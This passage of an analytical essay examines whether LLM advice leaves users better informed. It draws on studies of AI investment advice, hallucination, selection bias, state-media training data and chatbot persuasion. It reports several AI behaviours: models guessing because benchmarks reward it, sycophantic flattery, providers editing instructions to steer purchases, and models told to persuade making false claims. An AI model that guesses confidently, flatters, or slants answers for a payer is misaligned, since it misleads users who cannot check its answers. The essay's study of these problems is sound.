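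The respondents mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. This changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations of its causes, and their grasp of economic concepts stayed largely the same. The conversations lasted only five minutes and were mostly about budgeting, so the AI could have answered every question well without teaching the respondents much about economics.

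The experiment shows that advice from an AI affects what people do with their money, but the change in spending does not show that they were better off. Cutting back is sound advice for a household with expensive debts, but one that needs a new fridge this year and expects the price to go up may do better to buy it now.

### Whether advice counts as knowledge

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a woman to pay off her credit card before she saves anything, and she does. The card charges 20% and her savings account pays 4%, so every 1,000 she puts toward the card instead of savings leaves her 160 a year better off. She could not explain why, but she still seems to have learned something, because she now has a true belief about what to do, and in this case that is all she needs.

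The belief becomes unreliable when something changes. If the card company offers her a year without interest, she should put the money in the savings account for that year and then pay off the card, but she can only see this if she knows that the advice came from comparing two interest rates. The belief is also little help against someone who argues back, as the landlord did about the mark on the carpet. The user can go back to the chatbot for advice. That access is very useful, but she loses the help when the access ends, and she depends on whoever provides it.

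For the argument about power, then, a user who follows correct advice can count as knowing more, but only in a limited sense. Such knowledge is enough when a single decision settles the matter, such as which savings account to open, but often not in a negotiation, appeal or dispute, where the other side can reply.

Even in the thin sense, users know more only if they are less willing to follow bad advice. If they followed all of a chatbot's advice, their decisions would be exactly as good as its answers, and it would be more accurate to say that they had a good adviser than that they knew more. A study of investors offers some evidence on this.

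### Investors who bought more index funds

Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied customers of Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Her data, which few researchers get to see, link the investors' questions and the AI's answers to the investors' later trades. Her doctoral supervisor, Gupta (2026), writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* that the data contain 70,000 pairs of questions and answers.

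Finance professors have long told the public to buy index funds, which hold a little of every company in a market, instead of picking individual shares, but most people haven't followed this advice. After investors started using the assistant, the share of their purchases that went into index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta puts this at about 23% of the earlier level, which implies a rise from roughly 33% to 41%. The assistant often raised the subject itself, since investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their messages and it recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When an answer recommended buying something, investors acted on it within ten trading days 36% of the time.

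Baldinger measures the benefit as a fall in return loss, which is the expected return that an investor gives up, at a given level of risk, by holding too few different things. A single company's shares can collapse for reasons that hardly affect the rest of the market. An investor who owns only a few companies bears this extra risk, and on average earns nothing for it. A simple way to write the return loss is

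return loss = *S* × *σ* − *μ*

where *μ* is the return the investor can expect above that of a safe account, *σ* is how much the portfolio's value swings (its volatility), and *S* is the expected extra return that a well-diversified fund gives per unit of volatility. Suppose a fund has an expected extra return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, so that *S* is 0.3. An investor holds some cash and a few shares, with a volatility of 15% and an expected extra return of 3%. She could have had the same volatility by putting three-quarters of her money in the fund and the rest in the safe account, and her expected extra return would have been 0.3 × 15%, or 4.5%. Her return loss is 1.5 percentage points a year, or 150 basis points, since a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

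Using the assistant reduced the return loss by 43 basis points on average, and by 101 for the less diversified portfolios. On $100,000, that is an expected gain of $430 or $1,010 a year. Gupta compares the average effect to the gap between investors who are good with numbers and investors who are not. These are expected returns calculated from what people held, so in any given year, someone who replaced a few shares with an index fund may have earned less than if she had kept them.

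The main difficulty is that investors decided for themselves whether and when to use the assistant. Baldinger deals with part of this by using differences in when they started. Roughly speaking, she compares the change in an investor's purchases after starting with the change over the same months among investors who had not just started. Anything that affected everyone, such as a fall in the market, then cancels out. Gupta adds that investors were not drifting towards index funds before they started, and that the change appeared in the first month and was still there nine months later. But this can't rule out that some people opened the assistant because they had just decided to put their finances in order.

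A change that the investors did not choose gives better evidence. In December 2025 Mezzi rewrote the standing instructions that the AI receives before each question, to encourage it to recommend particular investments, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. The share of answers that explicitly recommended a purchase rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases going into funds rose by 8 percentage points under the new instructions and fell by the same amount after the reversal. A change in what the investors wanted could not easily explain this pattern.

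But the same episode casts doubt on how much the investors had learned. If they had come to understand why a broad fund suits most people, they should have kept buying funds after the AI began suggesting them less often. Instead, their purchases of funds rose and fell with the recommendations. They were apparently following the AI's advice, which was in their interest. A platform can therefore change what its customers buy by editing a few lines of text that it writes.

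The results may not hold for other people. The investors were customers of a wealth-management platform who had connected their accounts to it, so they already took some interest in their money. The assistant had access to their holdings, and Gupta reports that investors were more likely to follow answers that drew on the details of their portfolio. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot "what should I invest in?" gets less tailored advice. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and says she has no financial interest in it.

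What users learn also depends on what they ask. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several LLMs to recommend shares. The resulting portfolios were undiversified, consisted mainly of companies in the news, and did not earn significantly more than comparable investments. An investor who asks which shares to buy may therefore be steered towards the same mistake that Mezzi's customers were correcting.

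People also differ in how they ask. *AI Financial Advice* had a representative sample of people write their own requests for advice about spending and investing, gave these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen if people followed the answers for life. The advice would have moved them closer to what economic theory recommends, with larger savings and more diversified funds. But Blumberg (2026) reports that requests from women and from people who knew less about finance drew advice that led to less wealth. About two-thirds of the difference between men and women in the recommended share of stocks came from how they wrote their requests, and a third from the model being told their gender. The people who know least about money have the most to gain from advice but are also less able to ask for it well.

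### What the premise can claim, and compared with what

Whether a user "knows more" depends on what she would have done without the LLM. She might have done nothing, used a search engine or asked a professional, and the premise is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

The premise is strongest where users would otherwise carry on as before and the model has most of the facts. Investing is the best example, because Mezzi's assistant had access to customers' holdings and standard advice is right for most people. Simplified medical reports are another. In investing, though, the evidence is about better decisions, so the premise holds only in the thin sense. It also can't be extended to every kind of advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based assistant through WhatsApp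 and could not show any average effect on revenue or profit. Running a shop involves many open-ended problems, and no advice for shop owners is as reliably good as advising a saver to buy an index fund.

The premise is much weaker when LLMs are compared with search engines. In medicine, the best trial found that people with an LLM were worse than those with a search engine at identifying what might be wrong and no better at deciding what to do, although it used models from 2024. Learning a subject with an LLM takes less effort, and people may remember or understand less as a result. The premise again looks stronger for investing. *The Double-Edged Mind* compared an LLM, a search engine and no source of information in an experiment with 374 people. Those with the LLM were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay in it, which would benefit many savers in the long run. But the LLM also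 made people more likely to look for confirmation of what they already thought, so they may not have judged investments any better.

These studies hardly test whether people learn more from a language model than from a professional. A good doctor asks about symptoms the patient would not have thought to mention, and many conversations in the medical trial went wrong because those symptoms never came up. But a professional may have something to sell, as the mechanic and the dentist did, and then a less skilled adviser with no stake in the answer could leave the customer better informed. Many people are not choosing between a model and a professional anyway. Blumberg cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of Americans had asked an AI for financial advice, while only about 40% had ever worked with a human adviser.

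## Hallucination: what false answers do to a user who cannot check them

Mezzi's investors had apparently not learned to judge the advice they followed, but they gained from it because it was sound. The same habit is harmful when an answer is false. In May 2025, researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

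Those dates are hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the source of the story, defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. The plausibility is a large part of the problem, because a reader would be on guard against gibberish.

An outdated answer is also false, but it was once true. Suppose a country last year cut the limit on rental deposits from two months' rent to one. A model that learned from older text may still give the two-month limit, an error that a web search would probably correct. A limit of ten weeks' rent, which no law there ever set, would be a hallucination. A slanted answer may contain nothing false. It might list every deduction a landlord can make but leave out how a tenant can challenge them, and checking each sentence would not reveal the omission.

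### Facts that follow no pattern

During pretraining, an LLM learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so the model learns them almost perfectly. It also learns the capital of France, because so many pages repeat it. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model cannot work it out from the rest of the text if the text does not contain it. But the model has still learned that a date follows the words "Adam Kalai was born on".

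Kalai and his co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of sorting ready-made answers into true and false, when half are true and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting, by counting an answer as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

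rate of false answers ≳ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from small corrections". A model that has never seen Kalai's birthday can tell true dates from false ones no better than a coin toss, so it misjudges half of them. The formula then puts its rate of false answers close to 100%, as expected from guessing among 365 dates. One of the corrections concerns how well the model's probabilities match the training text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

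The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how often this happens. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample turned up only once, about a fifth of the next ones will probably belong to people not in the sample.

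Many of the facts that matter in a transaction are probably rare in this way. Thousands of pages explain the general rule about wear and tear, but the fee at one local court or the exclusions in one insurer's policy may appear on one page or none.

Models also give false answers for reasons other than rarity. They copy false statements from their training text. They process text in chunks larger than a letter, which is why several chatbots in 2025 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". They also invent titles of books and articles, even though real titles tend to appear in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

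### Tests that reward guessing

Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Companies train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess at a date has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

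In one case, scoring models by their number of right answers put the less trustworthy model first. On a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined many of the questions and made far fewer errors, but it ranked lower because it had slightly fewer right answers.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors, and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose the designers of a test want an answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*, between 0 and 1. They can set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A model that has a probability *p* of being right then scores, on average,

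*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. At 80% confidence, a model would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% confidence, it would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should respond "I don't know". A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

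Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025. The models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but not enough: with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. The researchers also tested a simple precaution: the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. With GPT-5, and no penalty mentioned in the question, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Many users would prefer the more careful version, but it would place lower in a ranking that counts only right answers.

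At least one ranking of AI models now counts false answers as well as correct ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, bases 10% of its index on accuracy on factual questions and another 5% on a low hallucination rate (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). This appears to matter commercially. When Google returned to the index's top three AI companies, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the new model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

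### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis also tests factual recall with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of 3,000 hard questions on subjects that include law, health and business. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score. It got 79% of the questions right, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%.

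Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was not yet on general release, had the lowest hallucination rate, at about 4%. This rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it measures how often the model answers when it should have declined. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon was among the models that got at least 45% of the questions right, which means that its false answers made up at most about 2% of all the questions. When Carbon gave a definite answer, it was right at least 95% of the time, compared with about 87% for Fable 5.2, which answered more of the questions. Carbon may therefore be the better choice for a user who can't check the answers, and Fable for one who can.

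A model can know more without guessing less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5 but also more wrong, so its net score stayed level. Still, models have improved a great deal. About a year ago, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current version of the test omits questions that had become too easy, so the scores understate the progress.

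Most people ask easier questions than these, but models sometimes get those wrong too. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes an exam from Google DeepMind that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, so it got about one easy question in thirteen wrong at least once.

A web search helps with facts that someone has published, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that found it reduces hallucination. But they also note that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual way of scoring models still rewards guessing. For news, the search matters more than the model's memory, because the model can't have learned about events after its training. The accuracy of the answer then depends on the pages the search finds and how well the model interprets them.

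In law, the best-known errors are court cases that do not exist. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. These numbers do not give an error rate, because they exclude filings in which lawyers used AI without trouble, and part of the rise may reflect wider use. In medicine, an error rate for the model alone would be of little use to a patient, because the British trial showed that much of the model's accuracy is lost when people use it.

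### What misplaced trust costs a car buyer

Akerlof's used-car market shows how an adviser's errors affect a deal. Half the cars are lemons, and only the owners know which. Suppose a buyer can now send a car's photographs and service records to an adviser that labels it "good" or "lemon", and that the label is correct with probability *a* for both kinds of car. Out of 100 cars, 50*a* good ones get the label "good", and so do 50(1 − *a*) lemons. That makes 50 cars, of which a share *a* are good. To the buyer, a car with this label is worth

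10,000*a* + 4,000(1 − *a*) = 4,000 + 6,000*a*

Owners of good cars want 8,000, so good cars sell again only if *a* is at least two-thirds. Even with an adviser that is right only 70% of the time, 70% of the good cars that had left the market can sell again.

The threshold *t* works like the penalty in the exam. At a price of 8,000, the buyer gains 2,000 if the car is good and loses 4,000 if it is a lemon. A mistake loses twice what a success gains, so *t*/(1 − *t*) is 2 and *t* is two-thirds. If owners of good cars wanted 9,000, the buyer would gain 1,000 or lose 5,000, and the adviser would have to be right five times out of six. The accuracy a chatbot needs therefore depends on the deal as well as the subject.

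Now suppose the adviser is right only 60% of the time. A buyer who knows this will offer at most 7,600, which is below the 8,000 that owners of good cars will accept. She won't get a good car, but she won't overpay for a lemon either. A buyer who believes the adviser is right 95% of the time will pay up to 9,700 for a car worth 7,600 on average. Her average loss is 400 if she pays 8,000 and 2,100 if she pays 9,700.

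The sellers gain what she loses. Suppose 100 cars labelled "good" sell for 9,700 each, and 60 of them are good. The buyers pay 970,000 for cars that are worth 760,000 to them. The sellers, who valued the cars at 600,000, are 370,000 better off. More good cars reach people who value them more than their owners did, so anyone who looked only at the number of sales would think the market had recovered. But the sellers take all of the 160,000 gained from trade, plus another 210,000 from the buyers. They only had to find out how much the buyers would pay, without lying or learning anything new about cars.

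A buyer also loses out when she trusts the adviser too little. If it is right 95% of the time but she thinks it is right 60% of the time, she offers 7,600 and misses cars that are worth 9,700 to her on average. The seller does not profit from this mistake, because he loses the sale. Calibrated trust, or relying on an adviser exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, avoids the losses from both too much trust and too little.

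Errors alone therefore do not defeat the first premise. A buyer whose adviser is right 70% of the time, and who knows this, is better informed than she was without it. But a buyer who trusts her adviser too much can end up worse informed than if she had never asked. One standard way to score beliefs is to take the gap between the probability a person gives to a claim and the truth (1 if it is true, 0 if it is false), square it, and average the results, so that a lower score is better. Without an adviser, the buyer gives every car a 50% chance of being good and scores 0.25. If she puts 95% trust in labels that are right 60% of the time, she scores

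0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36

which is worse. With that much trust, she would be better informed than before only if the adviser was right more than 72.5% of the time.

It is hard to say how often chatbot users lose money this way. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 19% of 2,000 American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that benefits if people distrust chatbots. A loss doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because a sensible investment can fall in value. The figure also leaves out everyone who gained.

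### Who notices the mistake

Noticing a false answer takes some knowledge of the subject, and people usually ask because they lack that knowledge. This is probably why physicians could tell the better medical chatbots from the worse and laypeople could not. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about car repairs and ten are wrong. A trained mechanic might notice eight of the errors and miss two, while a new driver might notice one and miss nine. The chatbot is then more reliable for the mechanic, who needed it less, although the new driver may still learn more from it because she knew so little.

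Sometimes nobody in a conversation can see the error. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an American city whose emergency service uses software to translate text messages in 55 languages. The dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation, but usually can't read the original. The person asking for help sees neither the translation nor any notice that software is producing one. Two native speakers who tried the system both ran into problems. It recognised Nepali only in its traditional script, though local Nepali speakers almost always text in Latin letters, and it had difficulty with dialects of Arabic. The software company had given the staff no test results. These were translation failures rather than invented facts, but the people who depended on the system were the least able to detect them, because they couldn't compare the two versions.

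The counterparty may well notice a user's mistake, but has a reason to correct it only if it hurts him. If a chatbot tells a customer that a repair worth 600 should cost 300, the mechanic will object, and may show her what the part costs. If it tells her that 900 is normal, he can say nothing and charge her that. So even if a model errs equally often in both directions, the errors left uncorrected will tend to favour the counterparty. A customer's mistake can also raise the price directly, as it did in an experiment where people gave a wrong diagnosis when they brought in computers for repair.

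Invented court cases are more likely to be discovered, because the opposing side has good reason to look up any case cited against it. The lawyers who cited them could have looked them up too, but being able to check an answer does not help a user who trusts it too much to do so.

### Experts and friends are wrong too

One reply is that every source of advice is sometimes wrong. Doctors misdiagnose, friends repeat rumours, and a search may lead to a page written by someone selling something. A chatbot's errors therefore count against it only if the user would otherwise have had a better adviser.

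This reply is right about errors, but it does not settle the question of trust. A human mechanic who is right 60% of the time costs the buyer the same 2,100 if she believes he is right 95% of the time. The comparison therefore depends on whether people can judge a chatbot's reliability as well as a person's, and they have had much more practice with people. A friend who is guessing often sounds unsure, and those who know him may know that he is good on cars and hopeless on tax. A chatbot can sound equally confident about a capital city and a local court fee, although it is far more likely to be wrong about the fee. After a hundred good answers about cooking and geography, a user may assume that its answer about her local court is just as reliable.

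Different people are also more likely to make different mistakes. If three tenants ask three friends about a rule, a wrong answer will probably stand out. If they all ask the same model, they may get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. Asking again in a new conversation exposes some errors, as it did with Kalai's birthday, but not those the model repeats every time.

In the chatbot's favour, many answers are much easier to check than to find. A tenant might need an hour to find the rule about cleaning costs in a long lease, but only a minute to read clause 14 once a chatbot has pointed her to it. Even a user who knows very little can catch an error this way, if she looks. But if the chatbot says only that 900 is a normal price for a car repair, she has nothing to look up, though she can still phone a second garage.

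## Selection bias: when true answers give a slanted picture

Selection bias in an LLM's answers is a slant that comes from which true things they include and leave out. A tenant who reads clause 14 of her lease will notice if her chatbot misreported it, but not if the chatbot left out clause 22, which lets her dispute a charge.

Statisticians also use "selection bias" for a flaw in how a study gets its subjects, as when Mezzi's investors decided for themselves whether to use the assistant. Selection bias in a chatbot's answer is a problem for the person reading it rather than for researchers.

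Every answer leaves something out. The omissions create a slant when the missing facts would have changed the user's decision and the omissions tend to favour the same side. Suppose ten shops sell the same washing machine. One chatbot lists all ten but gets a few prices wrong, some too high and some too low. Over many purchases, these errors favour no shop. A second chatbot lists three shops with the right prices and leaves out the cheapest. If it does this every time, the three shops take sales from the cheapest one. A buyer who phones the three shops will find that each price is correct, and may trust the chatbot more as a result.

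### How an adviser can profit without lying

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much an adviser can gain by choosing what to reveal. In their example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report every result. He can still design the investigation so that a judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that only 30% are guilty.

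The same numbers apply to a sale. Suppose a mattress suits 30 out of 100 buyers, and no buyer can tell in advance whether it suits her. She gains 10 if it does and loses 10 if it does not, so she buys if the chance that it suits her is at least 50%. Without advice the chance is 30%, so nobody buys. The table shows what happens when an adviser recommends the mattress to all the buyers it suits and to some of the others.

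| Who gets a recommendation | Chance that it suits them | Sales | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 it suits | 100% | 30 | 300 |
| Those 30, and 3/7 of the other 70 | 50% | 60 | 0 |
| Those 30, and half of the other 70 | 46% | 0 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the adviser recommends the mattress to the 30 people it suits and to three-sevenths of the other 70, which is another 30. The mattress suits half of the 60 people who get a recommendation, which is just enough to make them buy. The 30 it suits gain 300 in total, and the other 30 lose 300. If the adviser recommended it any more freely, a recommendation would no longer be worth following.

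The adviser can mislead buyers without lying. Suppose that all 30 buyers the mattress suits sleep on their side, and so do 30 of the others. The adviser asks each buyer how she sleeps and truthfully tells the side sleepers that the mattress suits half of people like them. It never asks about their weight, which would have shown which of them the mattress suits.

More generally, if a product suits a share *p* of buyers, and they buy only when the chance that it suits them is at least *t*, the adviser can sell to a share *p*/*t* of them, provided *p* is less than *t*. If buyers needed to be 75% sure, the adviser could sell to 0.3/0.75, or 40%, of them. If the mattress suited 60 out of 100 buyers, at the original threshold all 100 would buy it without advice, and the adviser would do best to say nothing.

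These buyers know the adviser's rule, so their trust in the adviser is calibrated. If they instead believed that every recommendation was right, the adviser could recommend the mattress to all 100, and they would lose 400 between them. Calibrated trust protects them from that loss, but it does not get them any of the 300 that full information would have given them.

Advice also makes the buyers' beliefs more accurate, improving their score from 0.21 to 0.15 on the scoring rule used earlier for the car buyer, where lower is better. So the first premise is true of these buyers, but they still gain nothing.

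In the model, the adviser follows a fixed rule and buyers know what it is. A chatbot follows a fixed rule fairly closely, since the same training and instructions lie behind its answers to millions of people, but the assumption that buyers know the rule fits badly because few users know what those instructions are. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the adviser can't do better by communicating in any other way if buyers reason correctly, though it might if they don't.

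### The text a model learns from

An adviser with nothing to sell can still give a slanted picture. LLMs learn largely from text that is free to copy, and governments publish a great deal of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public collection of Chinese web pages, of the kind developers use for training, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the pages, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, roughly 41 times the number of pages that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left most of the copied text in the collection.

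Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and modify, on more of this material. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model called it one, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy.

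Companies don't publish what their models learned from, so the researchers tested these models indirectly. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and nine assistants judged which answer was kinder to the Chinese government without knowing which language each came from. The assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. In another test, with an LLM as the judge, the difference was larger in bigger models. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language also tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. This last result is only a correlation, and people writing in Chinese may be kinder to China for reasons other than state control. But together with the experiment on Llama 2, it makes state media a likely cause. The researchers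 also repeated three of their six studies on the newest models available when the paper came out.

Censorship also works through omission. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, explains why the developers filtered their Russian text. Russian law suppresses writing that contradicts the state on certain topics, so a model trained on all the available text would get mostly the state's side of them. But filtering is also a form of selection, since the developers had to decide what counted as propaganda.

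The supply of free text is changing in ways that could make this worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) sorted pages from state-funded or state-run media in English training text into those from outlets with independent editors, such as the BBC, and those from outlets that governments control. The controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It rose sharply at the end of that period, mainly because independent publishers had begun to block the programs that collect web pages. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, but the share can be much higher in languages with little text online. In Uyghur, it was 17.8%.

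Waight and colleagues expect any large institution that publishes a lot of consistent text, including a company, to have an influence similar to a government's. This could affect the answers people get when they ask a chatbot about a deposit or a mattress. A manufacturer gives its brochures away, while a consumer magazine may charge for its test results, so a model could learn more from the brochures even if nobody intended it.

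### What the provider adds

Providers also shape models deliberately, through further training and standing instructions. Waight and colleagues mention two cases that became public. Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot, Grok, had steered it towards a particular political topic. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users publicised some that were historically inaccurate. Users noticed both because the results were odd. A chatbot that mentioned one company's products slightly more often would be much harder to notice.

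A much less conspicuous edit to Mezzi's instructions changed what its customers bought. Mezzi could have used the same method to promote a fund that paid it a commission.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for differences between providers by simply asking 19 models to tell them about each of 3,991 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then gave each model its own description in a new conversation and asked it what the writer seemed to think of that person. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did.

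That contrast doesn't show that the companies chose these views, because a Chinese company's model was probably also trained on more Chinese text. Training data is a weaker explanation for the differences among American models, which mostly concerned progressive values, because those models are trained on much the same English pages. Buyl and colleagues do not say which models are neutral, and they doubt that a neutral model is possible. They tested models from 2024, so the particular rankings may have changed.

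An owner's control also has limits. After an American immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, people on Musk's platform X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok replied that she had not, which annoyed many of Musk's political allies. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who recounts this in *Pro-social media*, reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He thinks models trained on such similar text will rarely differ on basic facts. An owner who wants a different answer has to work against most of what the model has learned.

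### Search results and paid recommendations

When a chatbot searches the web before it answers, the pages it finds can slant the answer even if the model has no slant. Li and colleagues tested this with territorial disputes. When they gave a model articles from one country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write largely for foreign readers.

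Companies have a similar reason to fill the web with pages that a chatbot will find, or to pay the provider directly. Suppose the mattress maker pays the provider 5 for each sale that follows a recommendation. The provider would earn 150 by recommending the mattress only to people it suits, and 300 by following the slanted rule. A labeled advertisement next to the answer is less of a problem if the answer stays the same, because the user knows that someone paid for the advertisement. If the payment changes the answer itself, a label can make her more careful, but she still won't know which mattresses the chatbot left out.

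Competition could discourage this, since a chatbot that gave better advice would be worth 300 to the same buyers, but only if they noticed the difference. A buyer who breaks even on average has no obvious reason to complain. Half of those who bought the mattress are happy with it, and the other half may blame bad luck.

### The user's own question

Some of the slant comes from users. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how people look things up. In one, people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear power, then wrote a search term to learn more. Those who already thought caffeine was harmful were somewhat more likely to search for its risks. They were mostly not trying to prove themselves right, since in a similar study about foods that participants chose themselves, only 8% said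 they wanted to confirm what they believed.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Random assignment means the two groups should have started with similar views on average. Afterwards their views differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime, even though ChatGPT's answers also acknowledged the other side. The model was GPT-3.5, and newer ones may give more balanced answers.

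A narrow question can also affect what people do. In one experiment, 52% of students who had searched Google for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

A one-sided question may make someone in a dispute overconfident. A tenant who asks why her landlord is wrong about the carpet may get five good arguments, all of them correct, without seeing the landlord's two better ones. If she then refuses a fair compromise, the answer can cost her money even though it was slanted in her favour.

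The provider can reduce this bias. In another study, Leung and Urminsky built two versions of a chatbot, one instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several points of view. People wrote their own questions about age and mental ability, and the broader answers left them with more positive views of how ability changes with age. Users rated both versions about equally useful and relevant. They did not seem to mind the broader answers, which is encouraging for a provider that wants to give balanced ones. But the similar ratings also suggest that users would not notice if a provider narrowed its answers for a worse reason.

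Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, goes further than answering a loaded question. A chatbot can flatter someone with false statements, but also with true ones, for instance by praising the strong parts of a business plan and leaving out the weak ones. Matthews considers sycophancy the main reason to doubt his optimism about LLMs, because chatbots have supported some users' delusions. He suspects, but isn't sure, that this mostly happens to a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the prospect of paying damages will push companies to reduce it.

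### How far a conversation can move someone

A slanted answer gives someone power only if people believe it. The largest test of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 LLMs instructed to argue for a given position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards it than people who had no such conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

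Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about each person, a common worry about chatbots, added less than one point. In general, the more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded. An LLM whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers rated 81% of 466,769 such claims as accurate. The models persuaded people mostly with true statements that were chosen to support one side.

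However, accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The researchers estimated that combining every technique would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

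In one of their experiments, a model told to make up information made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive, which suggests that falsehoods don't persuade better than facts. A model that has to produce 25 supporting claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones. If so, persuasion comes from the number of claims on one side, and the false ones are a by-product. A user who checked the claims would then catch some of the errors, but the answer would still be slanted.

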